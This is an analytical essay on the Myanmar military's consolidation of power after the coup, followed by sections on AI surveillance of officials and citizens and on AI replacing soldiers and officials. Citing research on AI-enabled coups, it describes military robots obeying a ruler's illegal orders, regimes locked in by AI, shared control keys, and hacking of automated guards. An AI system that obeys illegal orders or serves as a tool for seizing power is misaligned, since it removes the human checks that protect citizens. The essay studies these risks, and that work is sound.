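Defeats far smaller than the Myanmar army's helped bring down Damiba in Burkina Faso. Insiders told The Diplomat that senior officers cursed Min Aung Hlaing behind his back (*Myanmar*, 2024). The Irrawaddy's *Will the Myanmar junta boss step down?* reports that a monk who had helped set up pro-army militias told a rally that Min Aung Hlaing should hand over to his deputy, Soe Win. In August 2024 there were rumours that his fellow generals had removed him, until he appeared at a meeting with China's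 foreign minister.

Michaels reports that senior commanders left Min Aung Hlaing in place because they feared that a coup against him would damage the army's cohesion and the authority of the commander-in-chief's post. Suppose a general cares only about whether the army survives the war, and puts its chances at 60% under Min Aung Hlaing, 75% under a better commander and 20% if a coup splits the army. If he thinks the risk of a split is 30%, a coup gives the army a 58.5% chance of survival (0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 20%). That is lower than 60%, so he tolerates a commander he despises. He would act only if he thought the risk of a split was below about 27%.

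Officers also had a lot to fear if the army broke apart. USIP's *The Myanmar Military's Institutional Resilience* reports that people associated with the army now risk shaming and physical attacks. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that strong enemies can keep an army loyal.

Min Aung Hlaing had commanded the army since 2011, so he had had years to choose its generals. The Lowy Institute says his officers hold their posts largely because of their loyalty. Local commanders used to get rich from businesses in the areas they controlled, but USIP says he began restructuring these patronage networks to centralise power.

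This doesn't explain why captains and majors didn't act, as their counterparts did in Burkina Faso and Niger. The angriest may have left instead. Thousands of soldiers deserted or surrendered, and some officers quietly moved to Thailand or India. Desertion weakened the army, but it also removed people who might have plotted against its commander.

Senior officers who disliked Min Aung Hlaing soon also had a reason to wait. The constitution bars a president from commanding the army, so some hoped that an election would weaken his control over it even if he became president. Most of the evidence for this comes from unnamed insiders.

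### How the army recovered

The junta introduced conscription in early 2024. It has taken in 4,000 to 5,000 young men a month, or about 100,000 by early 2026, according to Crisis Group. The USDP supplied tens of thousands of these conscripts and helped raise local militias, which gave the party more bargaining power.

The army let local commanders authorise more air and artillery strikes themselves. Rulers who fear their officers usually avoid this kind of delegation, so Min Aung Hlaing either trusted his commanders by then or feared defeat more than he feared them. Resistance fighters had used armed commercial drones to great effect, and the army now acquired its own, along with equipment to stop the resistance's drones. China and Russia supplied this technology. Russia also sent technicians and advisers close to the front, and some reportedly supported combat operations.

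China helped the army most by getting some of its opponents to stop fighting. It pressed the MNDAA and the Ta'ang National Liberation Army (TNLA), another of the three groups behind Operation 1027, to accept ceasefires. ISP-Myanmar's *The State of Myanmar* (2026), an annual review by a Myanmar research institute, says China cut off water, electricity, internet access and supplies to pressure armed groups in the northeast. The MNDAA returned Lashio in April 2025, and the TNLA left the ruby-mining town of Mogoke that November. China also made the United Wa State Army, a powerful group on its border, sell fewer weapons to the resistance, which raised the price of ammunition.

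The army could then move troops elsewhere. It retook several towns north of Mandalay and on 10 March 2026 captured Tagaung, the last town the resistance held in Mandalay Region.

The military has done much worse against its two strongest opponents. The Arakan Army, the third member of the alliance, controls nearly all of Rakhine State in the west. In the north, the Kachin Independence Organisation (KIO) holds mines that produce rare earths for Chinese industry, which is partly why China has been more careful about pressing the KIO to stop fighting.

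E-International Relations considers Russia the junta's main supporter, ahead of China, while Crisis Group calls China's backing critical. China's role is easier to see in the north, where the army regained Lashio through Chinese mediation. But ISP-Myanmar warns against giving Beijing all the credit, and ceasefires would have helped the army much less if it had lacked the soldiers to exploit them.

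### An election and a new army chief

The junta held elections in three phases between December 2025 and January 2026. Its election commission had already dissolved the NLD, and voting took place in 263 of 330 townships. According to official figures in Newsday (2026), the USDP won about 44% of the vote and 339 seats. The USDP and the army's 166 appointees together held 505 of the 586 seats in parliament. Turnout was 54% where people could vote, so about a quarter of eligible voters in those places chose the USDP.

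The USDP's victory was larger than Min Aung Hlaing wanted. Michaels reports that Min Aung Hlaing and his allies had tried to limit it, because a strong party could bargain with him over the presidency. Before the election, USDP leaders were openly telling intermediaries that they would block him from becoming president.

On 3 April 2026 parliament elected junta chief Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes, according to DW's *Myanmar junta chief elected president* (2026). That was about 75 fewer votes than the army and the USDP had between them. The missing votes may reflect discontent within the USDP, but the other two candidates also came from the regime's side, so this is weak evidence of a revolt.

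Min Aung Hlaing had to give up command of the army to become president, and he had reason to worry. Ne Win, who ruled after the 1962 coup, died under house arrest. Than Shwe, the dictator who promoted Min Aung Hlaing, has lived under travel restrictions in conditions that ISP-Myanmar compares to house arrest, and his son-in-law went to prison. Any promise by a new army chief to protect his old patron was therefore hard to believe.

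On 30 March Min Aung Hlaing handed command of the army to General Ye Win Oo, a loyal former intelligence chief. Some insiders had expected the job to go to Soe Win, who had enough standing in the army to act independently, but several sources told Michaels that Soe Win refused it. Ye Win Oo's standing is weaker, so he will probably depend more on the president. However, Than Shwe's regime chose Min Aung Hlaing in 2011 for the same reason.

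The new president also kept most executive power away from the USDP. Former generals hold 24 of the 30 cabinet posts, according to Fulcrum's *The Myanmar Military's "New" Narrative* (2026), and the few party members in the cabinet have minor portfolios such as tourism. A new consultative council, which analysts say sits above the government, gives him another way to keep control.

Crisis Group concludes from these appointments that he faced no major internal pushback. The one apparent concession was the choice of Khin Yi, the USDP's leader, as speaker of the lower house. Michaels sees a more fragile arrangement that depends on constant bargaining. After the 2010 election, another former general, Shwe Mann, used the same post to challenge the president, and in 2015 he backed a failed NLD bill to reduce the army's power. Khin Yi has less room to do the same while the party and the army face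 a common enemy.

### The position at the end of 2026

How much of Myanmar the army controls depends on the measure. ISP-Myanmar estimated in January 2026 that armed groups held 37.84% of the country's area. It put the area beyond effective central control at close to half, counting places where the army has troops but no working administration. A year earlier the NUG had claimed full control of 95 townships, or 29% of the total, according to BTI (2026). Voting took place in 80% of townships, but in many of them only a few urban polling stations opened. Measuring by area also understates the army's position, because the army holds the main cities.

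The army kept gaining ground in the autumn. In November it said it had captured 11 bases on the border between Mon State and Bago Region in six days, including a regional headquarters of the NUG. Nobody has independently confirmed the claim, but it went unchallenged, according to ABC News' *Myanmar army seizes key resistance HQ and bases held by opposition* (2026). Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta Struggles to Establish Control in Chin State* reports that the army has retaken several towns in Chin State, but that local resistance leaders say it has very little administrative reach there.

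The change of government has brought civilians no relief. Nearly 80 people died in the last days of November, some of them in attacks on a wedding venue, a residential area and a school, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance*. The army said the school strike had hit only resistance fighters. The United Nations estimates that at least 100,000 people have died in the war.

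Soldiers and allied groups burned at least 17,136 homes between January and November 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Myanmar Military’s Arson Campaign Continues Despite Transition To Civilian Government* (2026). That is about 1,560 a month, compared with an average of roughly 2,080 between the coup and May 2026. The lower figure may reflect incomplete reporting from remote areas. More than 60% of the homes destroyed up to May were in Sagaing, the army's old recruiting ground.

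Min Aung Hlaing has done better with individual governments than with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which Myanmar belongs. Since April he has visited Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam. But ASEAN's leaders met without Myanmar in November. They said they might gradually restore its full representation if it made progress on their 2021 peace plan, which begins with an end to the violence. He replied that his government was reconsidering its relationship with the bloc. He plans his own peace conference in February 2028.

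### Failed consolidation, or late and partial?

The Lowy Institute's *Myanmar’s failed junta turns four* notes that the regime had arguably failed to govern the country, defeat its enemies and consolidate its position, but had survived despite repeated predictions of its fall.

The evidence that the army has failed to consolidate power is strongest outside the main cities. Five years after the coup, it still lacked effective control of close to half the country, including areas it had dominated in 2020. The economy had shrunk by about 16% since then, according to an Economist Intelligence Unit estimate cited by ISP-Myanmar. In 2026 the war in the Middle East caused acute fuel shortages, which worried a government that remembers the 2007 protests over rising prices. ACLED, which monitors conflicts, argues that the election can't resolve the crisis because most people don't accept it as legitimate.

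The case for late, partial consolidation rests mainly on what happened inside the regime. Min Aung Hlaing kept the army together through its worst defeats, outlasted a strike by several hundred thousand officials, and chose his own successor as commander. The army has been regaining towns since 2025, and neighbouring governments increasingly deal with him. Chatham House's *Myanmar ‘election’ shows the military regime is here to stay* (2026) judged in January that the regime was not about to collapse.

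The second reading, that consolidation has been only partial, fits the evidence since 2025 better. Min Aung Hlaing has consolidated his position within the army much more than the army has consolidated its control of Myanmar. Both gains could be reversed, since China could ease its pressure on the northern armed groups and Ye Win Oo could turn against Min Aung Hlaing, who appointed him.

By-elections planned for April 2027 in areas that missed the last vote will be a modest test of territorial control, because the army must hold at least part of a township to open polling stations there.

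## AI surveillance of officials and citizens, and automated enforcement

In the towns it holds, Myanmar's army now checks travellers against a national identity database to find people it wants to arrest. AI could give new rulers similar information about their own officers and officials, as well as the public.

### What AI changes in monitoring

Surveillance used to depend on how many people a ruler could hire to read and listen. Suppose 100,000 officers each send 50 messages a day. If a censor can read 1,000 a day, the ruler needs 5,000 censors, and he has to trust them all. A language model could sort the same five million messages overnight and pass on only the few that matter, such as those that mention both a garrison and a date. But it couldn't read encrypted messages unless the ruler's agents broke into the phones.

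Software can also link records that reveal little separately. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how China's Golden Shield, a police surveillance project, links local police lists of people considered a threat to stability with data from identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. When a petitioner on a list buys a ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the police in his home county, who send officers to stop him.

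Software can use linked records to calculate a suspicion score for each person, so that a small staff knows whom to investigate first. It can also impose a penalty, such as freezing a bank account or cancelling a travel permit, before any official has looked at the case. A clerk who sympathises with the offender therefore can't prevent the penalty by losing the file.

Better detection lets a ruler control officials with smaller penalties. Suppose a tax official would give up two months' pay to avoid serving an illegal government. If he has a 5% chance of being caught disobeying, the penalty has to exceed 40 months' pay to make him comply. If the chance is 50%, the penalty only has to exceed four months' pay.

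Small penalties also weaken the protection that strikers get from numbers. A ruler with 100 replacements can't dismiss 1,500 officials, but he can use payroll software to fine all of them at once. This works only on people who still draw a salary, and many strikers in Myanmar had already given up theirs. He would need control of such strikers' savings or pensions to fine them.

Monitoring would probably help a ruler most against officials who work slowly. Software could compare how long each tax office takes over similar files and pick out those that slowed down after the coup, but it would have trouble telling sabotage from a shortage of staff.

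### What the Chinese evidence shows

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with purchase records from local police and other security agencies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras.

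It is harder to establish whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, which helps determine whether people join protests that have begun elsewhere in China. In prefectures with one standard deviation more facial-recognition AI, weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had bought cameras too, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. The latter result counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have less unrest.

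The estimate measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, so it does not mean that AI cut Chinese protest by a quarter. Police still chose where to install the technology. The basic result is only weakly significant, though it is significant at the usual 5% level in some versions with more controls. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs. Firms that won security contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting, so a junta could buy products that Chinese police forces had already paid to develop.

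Xu studied what local governments do with better information. A ruler who can't tell determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to keep the discontented quiet with public services. Once he can identify the determined ones, arresting them is cheaper. The Golden Shield reached different places at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that did not yet. After the first phase, security spending rose 3.6 to 11.6% more in counties with the system, depending on the method, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly there.

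The second phase added street cameras, which 660 counties and city districts tested first. Annual recorded political detentions rose by about 0.1 more in each of these places than elsewhere, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. That is only about 60 extra detentions a year across the 660, but the data include only cases that outside organisations learned about. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most of the activists, or that activists had learned to hide.

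Greitens argued that well-informed security agencies use less violence, and Xu's result seems to contradict her. Both can be right if better information helps police arrest fewer people by mistake but also find opponents they would have missed.

Neither study observes a regime just after a coup. China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 and already had an obedient police force and detailed population records. Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships. A new junta might get much less from the same equipment. On the other hand, both datasets end by 2020, before language models could read large numbers of messages well. Xu also suggests that surveillance may lower the risk of a military takeover, because a ruler who stops protests early depends less on soldiers, but he does not test this.

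### Weak human checks

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, using public documents, audits and investigative journalism to trace each from the first idea to its current use. None of the regimes had recently taken power in a coup, and the study does not measure effects on unrest or a ruler's survival. It looks for features that help authoritarian practices and leaves features that restrain those practices for later work, so it does not show how often safeguards succeed.

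Human checks on automated systems may add little. Israel's army says analysts verify the names produced by Lavender, its system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. According to investigative reports, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the target was male, although the system had a 10% error margin.

A government can also turn an ordinary service into a police tool. Moscow introduced its Sfera facial-recognition system as a way to pay on the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents for protesting. Many past protesters also reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, before they had done anything.

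The software doesn't have to be advanced. In Xinjiang, Chinese police collect biometric, medical, location and phone data on the Uyghur minority, but Sania and colleagues report that simple rules determine who is detained. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, an Amsterdam model for detecting welfare fraud, after audits for bias that few juntas would allow.

### Myanmar's checkpoint database

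Myanmar's rulers took power in a recent coup. In 2022, their immigration ministry began uploading paper records for what it said were 52 million citizens, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025). The army also made people re-register their phones with an identity number and a photo of their face. These records support the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS), which officials use at checkpoints and hotels.

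Police probably began using the system widely in March 2025. A bus driver told Frontier that year that police had started carrying the tablets in March, and the army's count of arrests begins on 7 March. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, dates the system to March 2024. The army claimed 1,657 arrests by 21 May 2025, about 22 a day. The database holds details of about 50,000 targeted people, according to a report cited by Mizzima (2026). If the list was already that long in 2025, police caught about 3% of the people on it in eleven weeks.

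It is unclear how much of this work AI does. Human Rights Myanmar says the system can identify people from their faces alone, while Frontier's sources said officials were checking personal details by hand. Even without facial recognition, a linked database is enough to catch someone travelling under their own name. By July 2026, ACLED's *State repression increases under the Myanmar military’s new leadership* (2026) was also reporting AI-enabled cameras and a rise in targeted arrests. The army's data show it detained more than 20,000 people for online content between 2024 and May 2026. Human informers in pro-army networks still help by watching social media.

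Myanmar's government wants to link new electronic identity cards to the checkpoint system, which would help it track conscripts, according to Biometric Update's *Myanmar's digital ID strategy comes amid a fraught landscape*. This could make desertion harder, but it would do less to stop colonels from rebelling, because the army already knows where they are.

Where its control is weak, the army tends to shut down the internet instead. Monitors have counted up to 357 shutdowns in such areas, according to BNI's *Military Junta Increasingly Uses Surveillance Technology to Suppress Controlled States and Regions*. The database strengthens the army where it can already post police on the roads, but does not enable it to retake villages it has lost.

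### Iran's penalties by text message

Iran's government, which also did not come to power in a recent coup, has tried automated enforcement on a much larger scale. In April 2023 police began using cameras to identify women in cars who were not wearing headscarves. The car's registered owner received a text message, and further offences could lead to an order to keep the car off the road.

By mid-June 2023 the police said they had sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 orders to stop using a car, impounded 2,000 cars, and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. United Nations investigators later described Nazer, an app that sends a message to a car's owner when an approved user enters the number plate, location and time of the offence.

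Warnings cost almost nothing to send, but impounding a car takes officers and a place to keep it. Police impounded about one car for every 500 warnings. Penalising the owner reduces the need for officers, because it gives fathers, husbands and taxi drivers a reason to enforce the rule themselves.

Many women still appeared in public without headscarves, and in December 2024 the authorities put a harsher dress law on hold. Nobody knows how many more women would have gone without headscarves if the messages had not been sent. But the episode suggests that automated warnings deter people much less when so many disobey that the state can seriously punish only a few.

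### Chinese software for finding corrupt officials

Software can also monitor officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, a system the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with Communist Party inspectors. It could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers or a contract awarded to an official's relative. It had flagged 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

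Only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's area, had tried Zero Trust, and several in Hunan province had since switched it off. Researchers on the project said officials were uncomfortable with the technology, and its backers had kept the trials small to avoid wider resistance. They also said the system was poor at explaining why it flagged someone, which may also have been a reason to drop it.

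The account comes from one newspaper and relies partly on unnamed sources, and party inspectors have continued to promote other data tools. Still, if officials could block a system like this in China, a new junta that depends on inherited ministries would have even less power to impose one. It would also risk losing the cooperation it most needs, because officers who take bribes may support a coup leader because he lets them.

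### Finding 100 plotters among 100,000 officers

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 100 of an army's 100,000 officers are plotting a coup, and software flags 90% of plotters and only 1% of loyal officers. It would flag 90 plotters and 999 loyal officers. Only about 8% of the flagged officers would be plotters, and the software would miss ten plotters.

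| Share of loyal officers flagged | Plotters flagged | Loyal officers flagged | Chance that a flagged officer is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A real system would struggle to reach the lower rows. Coups are rare, so developers have few known plotters to train the software on, and the next group may behave differently.

The list is still useful as a starting point. If investigators wrongly clear 10% of the plotters and correctly clear 95% of the loyal officers, 81 plotters and 50 loyal officers remain. But this only works if investigators are willing to clear people. A secret police force that tortures suspects until they confess will "confirm" nearly everyone on the list.

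The ruler could decide that removing 1,089 officers, about 1% of the corps, is worth it to catch 90 plotters. False accusations are more dangerous to him if the accused keep their troops. If he questions the 999 loyal officers and sends them back to their units, and one in ten is angry enough to start plotting, he has created about 100 new plotters.

Large conspiracies are easier to detect than these numbers imply, because one captured member can betray the rest. If each plotter has a 20% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, a group of ten has an 11% chance of having no member flagged, compared with 51% for a group of three. Surveillance should therefore push plotters towards small groups that act quickly, though investigators still have to distinguish real plotters from false alarms.

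### False data and evasion

Officials supply much of the data that a ruler would use to judge them, so they can falsify it. In 2016, environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into air-quality monitors to get cleaner readings. A colonel whose promotion depends on a loyalty score can praise the ruler in every message, which worsens the dictator's dilemma by making real support even harder to tell from feigned support. The software may then learn to give low scores to loyal officers who complain openly and high scores to careful plotters.

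Bad records also cause problems when nobody has falsified them. Frontier Myanmar reports that a man in Myanmar's Ayeyarwady Region could not replace his lost identity card because staff found no number in the database for his grandfather, who had died in 1956. Clerks used to overlook such gaps. Human Rights Myanmar fears that facial-recognition systems developed mainly from pictures of men from the Bamar majority will misidentify women and minorities more often, but nobody has published a test of this.

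People can often avoid the surveillance system. Frontier reports that opponents of Myanmar's junta are advised to keep away from checkpoints. Army plotters can meet in person and leave their phones at home, which is safer but slower and makes distant garrisons harder to coordinate.

### The people who run the system

The people who run a surveillance database can sell its contents. In Yangon, a teacher who had joined the strike against the junta paid a broker 70,000 kyat, about $16, to find out whether the new records listed him as a striker. They did not, and he travelled without trouble. In Mon State, the spread of scanners has led to more extortion at checkpoints, according to BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system*.

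The person in charge could do far more harm to the ruler. He could delete a friend's record, invent evidence against a rival general, or hide a plot of his own. Myanmar's army had a similar problem with its intelligence chief, Khin Nyunt, who became powerful partly through what his service knew about other officers. In 2004 Than Shwe removed him and broke up the service, which left the regime with less information.

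A ruler could divide the data among several agencies so that no one person controls it all. But the system is valuable mainly because it links records, and rival agencies have reason not to share theirs. He could instead keep the master controls in the palace, but he would still need technicians he trusts, and possibly a foreign supplier.

### Can an inaccurate system still frighten people?

A surveillance system may not need to work well if people think it does. The tax official complies once he believes his chance of being caught is above 1 in 12, whatever the true figure is, and a few publicised cases may convince him. In June 2026 a Russian court sentenced a 15-year-old girl to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of Navalny, a dead opposition leader, on a bus stop in a district under police surveillance. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international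 market for digital surveillance* (2026) argues that a state needs less visible force if people know it can identify them afterwards.

However, the threat of punishment deters people only if obeying makes them safer. Suppose a faulty system leads to the dismissal of 10% of officials who disobey and 6% of those who obey. Disobeying then raises the tax official's risk of dismissal by only four percentage points, which costs him about one month's pay on average. Refusing is worth two months' pay to him, so he disobeys. A ruler can exaggerate how many offenders he catches, but this helps him much less if people see him punishing the innocent almost as often.

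People can also discover that a threat is empty. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance makes people in China regulate their own behaviour, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk. A woman in Tehran can learn from many short trips, and from her friends, how often a warning text leads to a harsher penalty.

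An officer can't safely test the system in the same way, because a single failed test could get him killed. If he suspects his phone is recording him, he may never ask colleagues what they think of the ruler, even if nobody analyses the recordings. A bluff should therefore last longer against coup plotters than against people who break everyday rules.

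## AI in place of officials and soldiers

Surveillance helps a ruler control the officials and soldiers he depends on. If AI could do their work, he might need very few of them.

### The argument for replacement

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could do these people's work, and its developers could train it to obey one person. Strikes would then lose their effect, since AI could replace the strikers. The ruler could also replace the allies who helped him seize power.

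Davidson and colleagues describe AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and public administration, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they said that existing systems fell far short of this. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no army has robots that can replace soldiers.

A ruler might get military robots that obey illegal orders without having to demand them. In one scenario, a country facing a hostile rival rushes to deploy military robots and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then obey some of the head of state's illegal orders. A junta could arrange this more easily than an elected president, because it can change the law by decree.

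*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that civil servants slow down any change of direction because they are numerous and usually outlast presidents. A ruler who relied on AI could change the behaviour of a whole ministry at once by editing its instructions, for example to move welfare payments from one group to another. The Bolsheviks needed more than three weeks to get five million roubles out of a State Bank whose officials opposed them, but an automated bank might have paid on the first day.

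Automation would also have benefited anyone who overthrew them. A state is more valuable to seize if whoever holds the passwords controls its machinery. The officer in the earlier example valued a successful coup at 10, a failed one at −20 and loyalty at 0, so he joined only if the chance of success was above two thirds. If automation raised the value of success to 15, he would join if the chance was above 57%.

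*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that automating the army, police and intelligence services would weaken their ability to restrain a government. These forces can overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and their members can refuse orders. The paper also compares a state funded by taxes from AI with one funded by oil. Neither depends on its citizens' work for income, so it has little reason to invest in them or give them a say.

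### Rule without an end

Dictatorships often change when the dictator dies, because his successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could prevent this. A regime could store a detailed record of its goals, keep many copies and compare them regularly to correct errors. AI systems would apply those goals to new situations and check one another's decisions. In principle, such a regime could last until an outside force stopped it.

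The claim is only that this would be technically possible, and Davidson and colleagues accept that other countries could prevent it if the coup leaders controlled just one state. It would also preserve only the ruler's instructions, so he would have to trust that, after his death, the AI systems would interpret them as he had intended.

### One safe ruler or a stable junta

In the earlier coalition example, officers with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 stay together because, if any two expelled the third, the stronger of the remaining two could then overpower the weaker. Suppose Officer 5 acquires armed machines that obey only him. If they add more than 2 to his strength, he is stronger than the other two combined and can rule without them. Officer 4 would need machines that add more than 4 to do the same, and Officer 3 would need more than 6.

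The balance changes even sooner if machines replace soldiers instead of adding to them. If the junta pays for the machines by cutting one unit of strength from each of the other two officers, those officers are left with 2 and 3. Any machine force, however small, then lets Officer 5 rule alone.

His partners can foresee this and have reason to act before the machines are ready, just as regular officers do when a ruler creates a rival force. But if Officer 3 helps Officer 4 expel Officer 5, Officer 4 will expel him next, and if he does nothing, Officer 5 will expel him. Officer 3 can avoid expulsion only by stopping the purchase or sharing control of the machines.

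Automation may therefore make a single ruler safer but a small ruling group less stable. A ruler is more likely to automate out of fear than to save money. In the earlier selectorate example, ten supporters drawn from a large pool cost him a total of 101 out of a revenue of 1,000, so replacing them all would save only about a tenth of his income, minus the cost of the machines.

### Shared control keys

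Davidson and colleagues suggest that orders to military AI should pass through several officials or need their approval, possibly with a veto for judges. In a junta, each officer could hold a digital key, and the machines would act only when enough officers used their keys.

If the machines need two of the three keys, no officer can use the machines alone. Any two officers could already expel the third, and the weaker of the two would still be in danger afterwards, so the officers keep the same reason to stay together. If the machines need all three keys, each officer has a veto, as in Chile's junta, but the machines might fail to act in an emergency. If each officer has a 10% chance of being out of reach, all three are available only 73% of the time, while at least two are available 97% of the time.

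Shared keys have other weaknesses. An officer who arrests a colleague and takes his key then holds two. Chile's commanders had their own troops to back up their vetoes, but an officer whose only power is a key is easy to arrest. The partners also have to trust that the engineers haven't made a secret fourth key. If one key can switch the machines off, a single plotter can disable the palace guard, but if it takes two, one officer can't stop an attack the others have started.

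The officers could instead divide the machines equally. Any two officers together would still be stronger than the third, and nobody would need to share a key. But each would have his own army, and Sudan shows how dangerous separate armies under rival generals can be.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, released the latest US inventory of government AI on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 in 2024, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses. The main types include summarising text, finding patterns in data, making predictions and running chatbots.

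The apparent doubling probably overstates the growth. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 total of about 2,133, which would make the increase 69%. FedScoop reported that NASA listed 425 uses, roughly 2,260% more than before. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflects both new uses and better reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that adoption varies widely between agencies.

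The inventory also has gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify common commercial tools in bulk unless their use was high-impact. It exempted the Defense Department and intelligence agencies from that certification, although they would be among the most important bodies in a coup. The number of uses is also a poor measure of replacement, because a tool that ten people are trying out counts the same as one that processes a million claims.

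The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk unofficially led in 2025, made the clearest attempt to combine staff cuts with automation. In February of that year, Schneier and Sanders wrote that the Trump administration was encouraging tens of thousands of federal employees to resign. An official who followed DOGE told The Washington Post that its ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines".

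Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* found few successful examples of automation and little saving by September 2025. The US government had dismissed immigration judges despite a backlog of millions of cases. A new ruler who dismissed officials before software could do their jobs would create some of the same problems that the Petrograd strike caused.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now do much longer jobs than before. The research group METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. In 2026 it rated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. But a 50% success rate is too low for paying an army. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 50-step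 job only 61% of the time, unless someone corrects its mistakes.

Autonomous weapons are further from replacing the people a ruler needs. Some drones can steer themselves to a target, but people still plan their missions, load their weapons and repair them. Russia's drones helped defeat Niger's mutineers in August 2026, but Russian soldiers were there too. No government has shown that it can guard a capital with armed machines alone.

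### Helping officials can weaken them too

AI could reduce officials' power without replacing all of them. In the earlier example, a ministry had 3,000 officials and the ruler could replace 100. An official would strike only if his risk of dismissal was below 1 in 12, so a strike needed more than 1,200 people. Suppose AI tools let 1,000 officials do all the ministry's work. Even if all of them went on strike, each would face a 1 in 10 risk of dismissal, which is above the 1 in 12 limit.

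The remaining officials might be harder to replace, though. If they handle the most difficult cases and know how to correct the software, the ruler might find only 20 people who could take over. Each striker's risk would then be 1 in 50, and a strike could work again.

It also matters who makes the final decision. A tax official who uses AI to draft a demand for payment can still refuse to send it. If the system sends the demand automatically and he only handles complaints, he can no longer stop it by refusing.

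### What AI would still depend on

AI needs chips, electricity and engineers, and most countries would have to import the chips and often the software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries to prevent extreme concentrations of power. This would leave most juntas dependent on foreign suppliers, who could raise their prices or withdraw, just as foreign guards can.

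A ruler could reduce this dependence by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer could not switch it off. The ruler would still need chips and technicians, but perhaps far fewer people than a ministry employs.

The number of officials he could replace is very uncertain. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level AI, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does. The range is wide mainly because estimates of the brain's computing power vary so much. A junta with a ten-thousandth of that company's capacity could run between 100 and one million copies. One hundred would not be enough to staff a large ministry, while one million is about the size of Myanmar's civil service before the coup.

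The remaining technicians would also have more power over the ruler. If there were only a few, he could pay them well or threaten them. But if no one else understood the system, he would have to bargain with them, as the Bolsheviks did with the State Bank's accountants.

Much government work also happens away from a desk. Software can calculate a farmer's tax, but someone has to find out how many cattle he owns and collect the money. Local officials know which records are wrong and which families are hiding a deserter. Davidson and colleagues expect robots to take over physical work too. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 with mass production. A cheap robot would still lack that local knowledge, and villagers might refuse to talk to it.

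The ruler may not need to govern every village to stay in power. If gas or gold revenue pays for the forces that protect the capital, he can neglect remote areas, as some rulers already do. The need for local officials is a greater obstacle to governing the whole country than to keeping power.

Hacking is a more direct threat, because a rival could turn the ruler's machines against him. Davidson and colleagues warn that military systems designed by one developer's AI might share security flaws. Suppose ten machine units guard a capital, and each software package has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a rival can exploit. If all ten units use the same package, the rival has a 10% chance of capturing them all. If each uses a different package, he has almost no chance of capturing all ten, but a 65% chance of capturing at least one.

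One military unit may be enough to carry out a coup if the others do nothing. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers overthrew Dahomey's president in 1967 and that ten carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. They recommend using powerful AI to find and repair flaws in critical systems before making it widely available.

### AI that exceeds its orders

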